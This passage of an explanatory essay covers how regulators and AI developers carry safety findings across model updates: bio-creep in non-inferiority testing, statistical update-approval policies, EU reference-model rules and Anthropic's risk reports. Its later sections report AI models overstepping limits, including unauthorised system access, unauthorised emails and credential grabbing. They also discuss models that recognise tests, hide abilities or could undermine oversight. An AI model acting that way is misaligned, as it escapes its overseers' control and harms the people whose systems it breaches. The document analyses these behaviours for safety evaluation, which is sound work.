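The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat this "conformity assessment" after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

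Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. As with an FDA plan, the provider gets permission for a defined set of future versions by describing them in advance.

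The two schemes differ most in who examines the description. The FDA reviews every plan before authorising it, and can ask for changes or authorise the device without the plan. Under the EU Act, the provider of a system that screens job applicants carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree to the planned changes beforehand. The Act also does not require a comparison with the original version or a non-inferiority margin. A provider could meet its requirements by setting a fixed accuracy target, which a new version could pass while performing worse than the old one.

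## Keeping quality from slipping over many updates

Bio-creep, in which small losses add up because each version only has to come close to the last, can seriously reduce quality over many updates. Suppose the company with the AI reviewer accepts any update that raises the miss rate by no more than half a percentage point. Ten updates could each pass while using the full margin, and together they would raise the miss rate from 2% to 7%.

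Medical statisticians first worried about bio-creep in drug trials. When a proven treatment exists, doctors often can't ethically give patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the standard one. Regulators may accept a small loss of benefit, particularly if the new drug is safer or easier to take. A slightly inferior treatment can then become the comparison for the next generation of trials, as Beryl and Vach explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (2011).

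### What makes drug trials slip

Regulators advise researchers to consider two limits when setting a non-inferiority margin, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. The new drug should keep part of the standard drug's benefit over placebo, typically at least half, and any loss must be small enough to be clinically acceptable. Researchers then use the narrower limit. This protects patients in a single trial, but if each drug kept only half of its predecessor's benefit, the fourth drug would have an eighth of the first drug's benefit.

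Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often bio-creep would happen. Each series began with a trial against placebo, followed by ten trials in which a new drug had to keep half of the standard drug's benefit. Bio-creep was rare when a drug's benefit stayed the same from one trial to the next. At most 6% of these series led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings fewer than 1% did.

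The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16% of series then approved an ineffective drug. Recording five times as many events per trial lowered this only to 10%, because the extra data didn't correct an outdated estimate of the standard drug's benefit.

In one of these settings, Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that the series that failed had gone through an average of 5.7 standard treatments, against 3.2 in the others. Their first trials had also given higher estimates of the first drug's benefit, and researchers had used those estimates to judge every later drug. Only 19 of 1,000 series failed in that setting, so the averages are rough, but they suggest that going through many standard treatments and overestimating the first drug's benefit both raise the risk of failure.

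Poorly run trials add to the risk by making the treatments look more alike than they are. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A software company would have the same problem if its test of a new version sent some requests to the old version by mistake.

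### Updates as a series of tests

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) argues that bio-creep is a greater risk for software than for drugs. Developers can change software quickly and easily, and they can use the results of earlier tests when they design the next version. They may also have commercial reasons to release changes that improve nothing, such as making it hard for competitors to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

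Feng and colleagues treat a series of updates as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test starts by assuming that the update is unacceptable, and the developer may release it only if the data give strong evidence against that assumption. If mₖ is the k-th measure of performance and εₖ is its margin, an update is acceptable when

mₖ(new) ≥ mₖ(old) − εₖ for every measure, and mₖ(new) > mₖ(old) for at least one.

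So no measure may fall by more than its margin, and at least one must improve. The definition doesn't specify which old version to compare against, and the policies that Feng and colleagues studied differ mainly in that choice.

| Policy | What a candidate must do |
|---|---|
| Approve all | Nothing |
| Test against the last version | Be acceptable compared with the version now in use |
| Test against the first version | Be acceptable compared with the original |
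| Limit bad approvals | Be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, within a shared error allowance |
| Limit bad approvals, with credit | The same, but proven improvements increase the allowance |
| Never update | Nothing can pass |

### Twenty acceptable steps downhill

Suppose we measure the software's sensitivity and specificity, each with a margin of 0.05. The first update loses 0.025 of sensitivity and gains 0.0125 of specificity. The second gains 0.0125 of sensitivity and loses 0.025 of specificity, and later updates keep alternating.

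| Updates so far | Sensitivity, compared with the original | Specificity, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Each update is acceptable when compared with the version before it, because it loses only half the margin on one measure and improves the other. Yet a product that started at 80% on both measures would be at 67.5% after twenty updates. A perfectly accurate comparison with the original would have stopped the second update, because by then the product is worse on both measures.

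Feng and colleagues simulated this decline, using samples of patients to decide whether each candidate passed. They also simulated a developer whose candidates improved for fifteen steps, then alternated between ten steps of getting worse and ten of getting better. They counted an approval as bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The table gives the largest average number of bad approvals in any 15-step window.

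| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | Not reported | No better than chance | 15 | 76.2% |
| Test against the last version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 79.1% |
| Test against the first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 76.6% |
| Limit bad approvals | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 78.7% |
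| Limit bad approvals, with credit | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 78.7% |
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |

Testing against the last version allowed bio-creep when candidates steadily got worse, but it gave the best average performance when their quality rose and fell. Testing against the first version stopped the decline in the first case. In the second case, though, the first version was so weak that candidates much worse than the current version could still beat it.

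A company can't know in advance which kind of candidates it will get. The two policies that limit bad approvals did nearly as well as the best alternative in both cases, but they fall further behind when almost every update is good. In another simulation, the developer kept retraining on a growing set of data, and average sensitivity was 92% with automatic approval and 82.5% with either of these two policies. All the policies that allowed updates ended with versions above 95%, so the two policies delayed the improvement but didn't prevent it.

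### How the controlled policies ration their errors

Under both controlled policies, the company compares a candidate with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It can run each comparison at the full significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. A bad candidate is approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, and each bad candidate has only one such comparison.

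The company has to correct for the number of candidates it tests. In the simulations, the significance levels of all the candidates in a 15-step window could total at most 0.2, or about 0.013 each if split evenly among fifteen candidates. Once a candidate's test leaves the window, its share becomes available again. Without a window, the 0.2 total would eventually be used up, and even very good updates would have almost no chance of passing.

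The policy with credit increases the allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone doesn't increase it, because a developer could otherwise collect credit by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

These guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same, that the monitoring data represent it and that the labels are reliable. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer where confirming a diagnosis would take up to 30 months, and the test result might change what doctors look for in the meantime. They also simulated a population that changed so much that the better of two versions at one time was the worse at another. In that simulation, the policy that limits bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating.

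### Passing the same test again and again

The simulated developers collected new data at every step. A company with few known defects will be tempted to test each update on the same ones, and the results can mislead it even if its developers never see the cases.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who submitted 50 modifications and learned only whether each had passed on a fixed set of 100 cases. The original model was the best possible, so every modification was unacceptable. The developer adjusted one part of the model at a time and kept going in any direction that passed. With an ordinary test at the 10% level, the chance of approving at least one inferior model was 75%. By the end, the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, had fallen by 0.025 on average, although according to the tests it had risen by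 at least 0.02.

A single pass or fail reveals little about the test set, but the developer can respond to all the earlier results when choosing the next candidate. Before round t there are 2ᵗ⁻¹ possible histories of results, and each could lead to a different candidate. Over fifteen rounds there are therefore up to 32,767 possible tests, even though the developer runs only fifteen. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among all the possible tests would leave about 0.0003% for each, so few updates could pass.

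Feng and colleagues instead transfer the allowance of each successful test to later tests, and their more powerful methods also account for how similar the candidates are. In a simulation where most updates were beneficial, equal division approved an average of two updates, while their methods approved 4.5 to 5.5.

The problem is worse when an AI system proposes the updates, because it can try hundreds. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. When they always kept the candidate with the largest gain on the same 2,000 cases, about one in five accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Their method, REUSE, accepted no such changes in 30 runs and ended with almost the same total improvement, 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04.

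REUSE tells the developer only whether a change has passed. If there is one candidate per round, the test in round t, after p earlier approvals, gets an error allowance of

α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p)],

where α is the total allowance and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p approvals among the earlier rounds. The allowance shrinks as the number of possible histories grows.

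For the AI reviewer, this could exhaust a test set within a year. Suppose the company updates it monthly, sets α at 5% and always tests on the same 1,000 defects, of which the original version missed 20. In the first month the allowance is 0.0125, so an update with no new errors needs at least seven repairs. In the twelfth month, after five approvals, the allowance is about 0.00000002, and the update needs at least 26 repairs. No update could pass, however good, because the original version missed only 20 defects. REUSE requires proof of improvement, which is stricter than non-inferiority, but any company that keeps reusing its cases will eventually need new ones.

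### New cases for every update

Fresh cases stop a developer from adapting to the test, but over many updates a bad version can still pass by luck. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) solve this by making the tests steadily stricter. In its simplest form, their rule gives the r-th update a share 6/(π²r²) of the total error allowance. The shares add up to 1 over an endless series of updates, so the chance of ever approving a bad version stays within that allowance.

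The table applies this rule to the AI reviewer, with a total allowance of 5% and a required miss rate below 1%.

| Update | Error allowance | New defects it must catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 348 |
| 12th | 0.021% | 843 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 1,265 |

The number of cases needed grows slowly, but the company needs a new set for each update. Twelve monthly updates would require more than 8,000 defects, while the company's own 1,000 changes a week contain only about 1,000 defects a year. It would have to create most of the cases, for instance by inserting defects into sound code.

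Sun and colleagues simulated their test data. One of their AI analysts judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product, and it was allowed to accept at most 5% of products that don't. In each of ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update meant to help the analyst recognise more equivalent products.

Across 20 runs, their method never released a version that exceeded the 5% limit, whereas using a fixed benchmark released such a version in 20% of runs. Approving every update that recognised more equivalent products broke the limit in all 20 runs. An analyst can recognise more equivalent products simply by accepting more products of every kind, just as a reviewer can catch more defects by flagging more code, including sound code. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, likewise checks every change to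 a self-modifying agent against a fixed error budget.

The guarantee from Sun and colleagues covers only the conditions they simulated. When they tried 690 other conditions, the released versions stayed within the limit in at least 666, and the highest error rate was 5.8%. That is reassuring about their analyst, but inserted defects may differ from programmers' accidental ones by more than those conditions differed from the simulated ones. The company should therefore keep some naturally occurring defects in each test, even if there are too few to meet the requirement on their own.

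### When the work itself changes

A model can get worse at its task even if it is never updated. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict star ratings, then left it unchanged. Over the following decade, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

No single approval policy was best in all of Feng's simulations. Repeated significance tests worked well when the data were stable, but badly when the population shifted after each approval. Feng's method gives more weight to policies that have done well recently, and it can also abstain, which in practice could mean passing the case to a human expert. This keeps the average loss below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin. The method requires correct labels for a representative sample at every step and a limit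 on how fast the population can change.

More recent methods need fewer assumptions about drift but give weaker guarantees. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) adjusts a decision threshold after each case, based on whether the last decision was wrong. Its long-run error rate approaches a chosen target whatever data arrive. The AI reviewer could use such a rule to decide when to ask an engineer, if someone later finds out which decisions were wrong. But a good long-run average can include a bad month, so it wouldn't show that the latest version is sound. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a related procedure that starts a new stage whenever it detects substantial drift. A company could use similar drift detection to decide when to replace its test cases early.

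### Keeping an anchor and a short chain

A company can limit bio-creep by keeping one fully assessed version as an anchor and comparing every later version with it. It needs to keep the version itself as well as its score. Suppose the anchor caught 98% of defects two years ago and a new version catches 96% today. The new version may be worse, or the defects may have become harder to find. Running both versions on today's cases would separate the two explanations. It would also avoid assuming that the standard performs as well now as it did in the original trial, which is the assumption that failed in the drug simulations.

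*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies the same principle to the length of a treatment. If researchers test ever shorter courses, each against the last one that passed, the cure rate can gradually fall. Testing all the lengths in one trial avoids this. Drug researchers can't always repeat the original comparison, so *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the standard drug's original placebo-controlled trials. Software companies have an easier task because they can often rerun an old version for little more than the cost of computing.

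The anchor must be good enough to be worth matching. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that a non-inferiority result is useful only if there is strong evidence for the standard. If the first version is weak, later versions could lose their gains and still match it, as in the simulation where candidates rose and fell. The company should therefore also compare each candidate with the version in use. The FDA asks for both comparisons in its change control plans. The company should move the anchor only to a version that has clearly beaten it on new cases. If it picked the version with the best score on a reused test, it would probably choose one that had been lucky and so overrate the new anchor.

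If a new version can't be compared directly with the last fully assessed one, the company should limit the number of comparisons linking the two. If each version may be up to half a percentage point worse than the one before, four links allow a loss of two points. If each comparison also has an independent standard error of half a point, the estimate across four links has a standard error of one point. Feng, Emerson and Simon doubt that any automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

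A customer who rents a hosted model may lose access to the anchor, the fixed version that later updates are compared with, when the supplier withdraws it. Before then, the customer should test the anchor and its intended replacement on the same new cases, and also fully assess the replacement on its own. Otherwise, the evidence for the next series of updates will start from a comparison that nobody can repeat.

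## How AI developers and the EU carry safety findings to new models

The developers of the most advanced AI models also have to decide which findings carry over to a new version, but many of their findings concern catastrophes that have never happened. They can't wait for a model to help people build biological weapons and then count the cases, as a company can count the defects its reviewer misses. Instead, they rely on tests of dangerous abilities and on the argument that a new model resembles an old one that caused no alarm. The EU has a rule for when developers may use this argument, and Anthropic has set out its own version in a series of risk reports.

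### The EU's reference models

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are meant to be the most capable models on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, gives providers one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission has since confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

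The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have another year, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

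The Code requires a provider to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It requires less for a "similarly safe or safer model", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. To qualify, the model must compare well with a "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk, including the four that the Code names: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

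A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models. For someone else's model, the provider needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

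The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
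- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

The company requires a new version of its AI reviewer to do at least as well as the old one, while the EU benchmark test requires a new model to do no better, because greater ability can mean greater danger. A provider could use the EU rule for a smaller, cheaper model or a modest update. A model with clearly greater general ability would fail the test for every risk, even if it had become no better at biology or hacking.

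The rule also keeps chains of inherited claims short. Suppose model A has completed the full assessment and model B qualifies by comparison with A. If B skipped parts of the assessment, it can't serve as the reference for model C, so the provider has to compare C with A or assess C in full. Small increases therefore can't build up across comparisons, as they do in bio-creep. The exception for models that predate the Code protects less well against this buildup, because such a model may serve as a reference without having completed the Code's assessment.

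The Code doesn't say how large a "negligible" margin may be, and the size matters because benchmark scores vary by chance. Suppose a provider runs ten benchmarks of 400 questions each on two equally capable models that get about half the answers right. The difference between their scores on one benchmark has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With no margin and independent errors, the new model would have only about one chance in a thousand of scoring no higher than the old one on all ten. A margin of 7 points raises that to 79%, but a model that really is 3.5 points better on every benchmark would then pass 18% of the time. With 10,000 questions per benchmark, a margin of only 1.4 points would give equally capable models the same 79% chance of passing. The Code does require a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, which should push providers towards larger tests or lower scores.

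### What the rule waives

The provider of a similarly safe model still has to identify its risks, evaluate it, watch how people use it and report serious incidents. It also has to explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions. Most of the requirements that are relaxed involve scrutiny by outsiders.

| Usual duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have qualified outside evaluators test the model | Waived for that risk |
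| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Waived for that risk |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report, where the risks make this necessary | Waived |

This saves outside evaluators from repeating work on a model that hardly differs from one they have already tested. But the provider chooses the benchmarks, runs them and judges which differences are material, and the waiver removes the outside evaluators who might disagree. This is a particular problem for the test for known differences, because a provider that looks less closely at a model's tendencies will know of fewer differences. Tests of ability alone could have missed the rise in deliberate rule-breaking that Li and colleagues found between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

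Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Code as a whole in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds evaluations of biological risk hard to compare between providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. These differences matter less when the reference model comes from the same provider, which can run identical tests on both models, but they would matter a great deal if a provider relied on another company's published scores.

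A reference model can lose its status, for example if a serious incident gives reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference for any model that relied on it. Otherwise, it must complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for that model. Six months is a long time if both models have the same fault, but the Code partly addresses this by treating an incident involving a "similar model" as a possible reason to update a risk report. The term includes reference models and the models compared with them. If the provider concludes that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must act before continuing, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

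### When a model needs a fresh assessment

The Code requires a new full assessment when something materially undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable. Its examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses and better methods of evaluation. A provider making such a change deliberately must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter evaluations at points it sets in advance, defined by time, computing power, stage of development or access.

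These triggers can apply even when a model's weights stay the same. Suppose a provider gives an existing model a tool that can run programs on a user's computer. The model may score the same on biology questions, but it can now do things that earlier assessments didn't consider. If the change in its abilities or use is material, the provider has to assess the model again.

OpenAI and Google have accepted these triggers by signing the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work fits the Code. Early policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used a simpler trigger, the growth of "effective compute", meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute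 more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, set the figure at fourfold, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three have since revised their policies. Compute is easy to measure, but a threefold increase would have required new tests at OpenAI and not at the other two, which suggests that nobody knew how much growth was safe to ignore.

Anthropic has also tried defining in advance which later models an assessment would cover. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 but listed the conditions under which its analysis would apply to a successor. It left out most evidence from Opus 4's use after release, so that its conclusions would not depend on a record that a successor would lack. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

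Anthropic publishes a system card with test results whenever it releases a model. In February 2026, it expected to also publish a broader risk report every three to six months. The August risk report covers the period up to 15 July, so it doesn't include Claude Opus 5, which came out later.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A model with such goals would pursue a harmful aim consistently across many situations and hide that aim when it could. Tests can miss such a model, so Anthropic also drew on its experience with earlier models.

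Customers had used those models widely, including for important work. Anthropic reasoned that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had been pursuing such goals, and it had seen none. It concluded that its development process tends to produce models without such goals. Because Opus 4.6 was close to Opus 4.5 in training and ability, Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the new model had them. It considered a dramatic change in the model's alignment unlikely, and thought it would probably have caught a smaller change for the worse.

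Anthropic called this reasoning "not a fully general form of argument" and said that nobody could use it to declare all future models safe. It applies only when the predecessor had similar training and isn't dramatically less capable, and when the record shows no significant warning signs despite active efforts to find them. Anthropic combined it with an alignment assessment (tests and investigations of the model's behaviour and goals) and with evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide such goals from that assessment. It considered none of the three sufficient alone.

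The value of the clean record depends on how likely wide use was to expose a bad model. If there was initially a 10% chance that the earlier model had hidden goals, a clean record lowers it to about 2% if wide use would have exposed such goals 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would have exposed them 20% of the time. Both figures are for the earlier model and don't include the added risk that the new one differs.

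A long record for one model can't do much about that last part. A billion conversations may reveal a great deal about the model that had them, but that model is only one result of the process that trained it. Even after ten clean models in a row, the chance that the next one breaks the pattern would be about 1 in 12, by the same calculation as for the company's ten harmless updates. Lowering that chance further requires evidence about the training itself.

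In April 2026 Anthropic applied the argument to Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that the capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic therefore gave the argument less weight than before, but still thought that enough of the relevant development process had stayed the same to provide some evidence about the new model.

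Anthropic also discounted some of its older experiments, in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave. They found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But those experiments used models no more advanced than Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic wrote that the difference in ability significantly limited its confidence that the findings would hold for Mythos Preview.

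Anthropic was right to give the earlier models' record less weight, but it did not say how much weight remained, so readers of the April report can't tell whether the conclusion still depended heavily on that record or hardly at all. The company with the AI reviewer could state a discount weight of 0.31 and show which assumptions it required. A number might have implied more precision than anyone has, but Anthropic could still have said whether it would have reached the same conclusion without the record.

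Mythos Preview scored so far above its predecessor that the EU rule would not allow any safety findings to carry over. Anthropic used the old record more modestly, as one part of a new assessment rather than a reason to skip one.

### The argument in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again claims that experience with earlier models makes hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely, this time in Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that this claim depends on models being unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which are abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and oversee them. If a model had such abilities, the absence of warning signs would be much weaker evidence against misalignment.

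This dependence will weaken the argument over time. Opus 4.6's clean record is useful partly because the model was probably too limited to hide a harmful aim across so much use. When Anthropic assesses the successor to Model 2, the record will come from models that may be better at hiding one. In the example above, that change raises the suspicion from 2% to 8%, even if the newer record is just as clean and much longer.

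Model 2 looks like a small step from Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as better in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that it was a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's reasoning, the earlier record should count for more when the gap between models is smaller.

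But Anthropic was also losing the ability to measure the gap. Its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the August report, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If two models both solve nearly every task in a test, their equal scores don't show that they are equally capable. The EU's benchmark test has the same problem, since a stronger model can score the same as its reference model once both are near the maximum. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, but this helps only if a hard enough one exists.

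The report lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The LessWrong summary also reports less confidence in one part of the report's case, the experiments with deliberately misaligned models, because agents from another company, OpenAI, broke into the platform Hugging Face.

### Old tendencies with new abilities

An earlier model's clean record is weak evidence about actions it couldn't carry out. A model that can't break into a computer will never do so, whatever its inclinations. If its successor can break into computers, the old record provides no direct evidence of how often it will.

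A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous even when it behaves better. Suppose an old model tries to get around a security barrier in 2 of every 1,000 tasks where it meets one, and 1% of those attempts succeed. It gets through 2 times in 100,000 such tasks. Its successor tries half as often but succeeds half the time, so it gets through 50 times in 100,000. An assessor who compared only how often the models tried would report an improvement. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its April report, though without calculating such rates. It said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned released model, yet rated the overall risk higher than for previous models.

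Several incidents in 2026 fit this pattern. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment left them with internet access. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. In all these cases, the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

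Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both traits. The February report also mentioned that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and had aggressively acquired login credentials in internal use. Anthropic thought such failures were unlikely to contribute to the dangers it was assessing, because they seemed to come from eagerness to finish the task rather than from a hidden goal.

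That explanation may well be correct, and the incidents don't refute the narrower claim about hidden goals. But they do show the danger of treating a long record without one kind of warning sign as evidence of general safety. The earlier models had shown a fault that could lead to a serious incident in a more capable successor, so the list of known faults was the most important part of their record. SC Media reports that Anthropic cited its models' cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for this category of risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

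The record was also incomplete. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents* describes how the company found the three July cases by using AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, after publishing the February and April reports. A developer's statement that it has seen no warning signs is therefore only as reliable as its search for them, though one missed incident doesn't show that many others remain.

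Anthropic has also had to revise an earlier safety finding. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report downgraded a verdict from February. A developer that carries findings forward therefore needs to know which later conclusions depend on each one. Otherwise it may correct the original finding but leave unchanged the assessments of later models that relied on it.

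### Models that recognise a test

Comparing two models' test results can be misleading if one model is better at recognising tests. Suppose both models break a rule 2% of the time, except when they recognise a test, in which case they never break it. The old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one 80%. In testing, the old model breaks the rule 1.6% of the time and the new one 0.4%, so the new model looks four times as safe even though it breaks the rule just as often in real use. If its real rate had doubled to 4%, it would still look twice as safe.

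The comparison works better when both models recognise tests equally often. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about being tested roughly as much as Opus 4.5 did. It found that this had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with harmful requests. The similarity supports comparing the two models, as long as their written reasoning usually shows when they recognise a test. By August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its case that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

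Deliberate underperformance would create a similar problem for the EU rule, because the rule requires a lower score and a model that hid its hacking ability during a benchmark would get one. The Code addresses this by applying its general evaluation standards to the benchmarks, so the provider must try to bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk of deception. How well this works depends on whether current methods can overcome a capable model's attempts to hide its abilities.

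Results from ordinary use are less exposed to this problem, because a model serving real customers has less reason to think it is being tested. This is the main advantage of Anthropic's argument over a simple comparison of test scores. But Anthropic concedes that a model could decide it is too risky to get caught, and then do nothing harmful, or only things that would go unnoticed for months, so its clean record would not show that it is safe. The company thinks such a model is very unlikely to appear without intermediate failures that would have revealed the problem. This is plausible if abilities grow gradually, but much less so if they can change suddenly with scale, a possibility the August report leaves open.

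### What outside reviewers could check

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the case in Anthropic's February report that its models posed little risk by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's size, wording and broad questions. A finding this uncertain for the model it describes provides very little evidence about a successor, however similar the two models are.

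METR also noted that the report and its own review apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Mythos Preview. Similarly, the EU rule lets a finding extend to a model of equal or lower ability but not to a clearly stronger one.

The August section on misalignment, which contains the argument from earlier models, received a shorter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but they would need access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's searches of them to check that earlier models showed no warning signs. Jurkovic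 and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, and Anthropic has announced that independent evaluators will get more information than these reviewers had.
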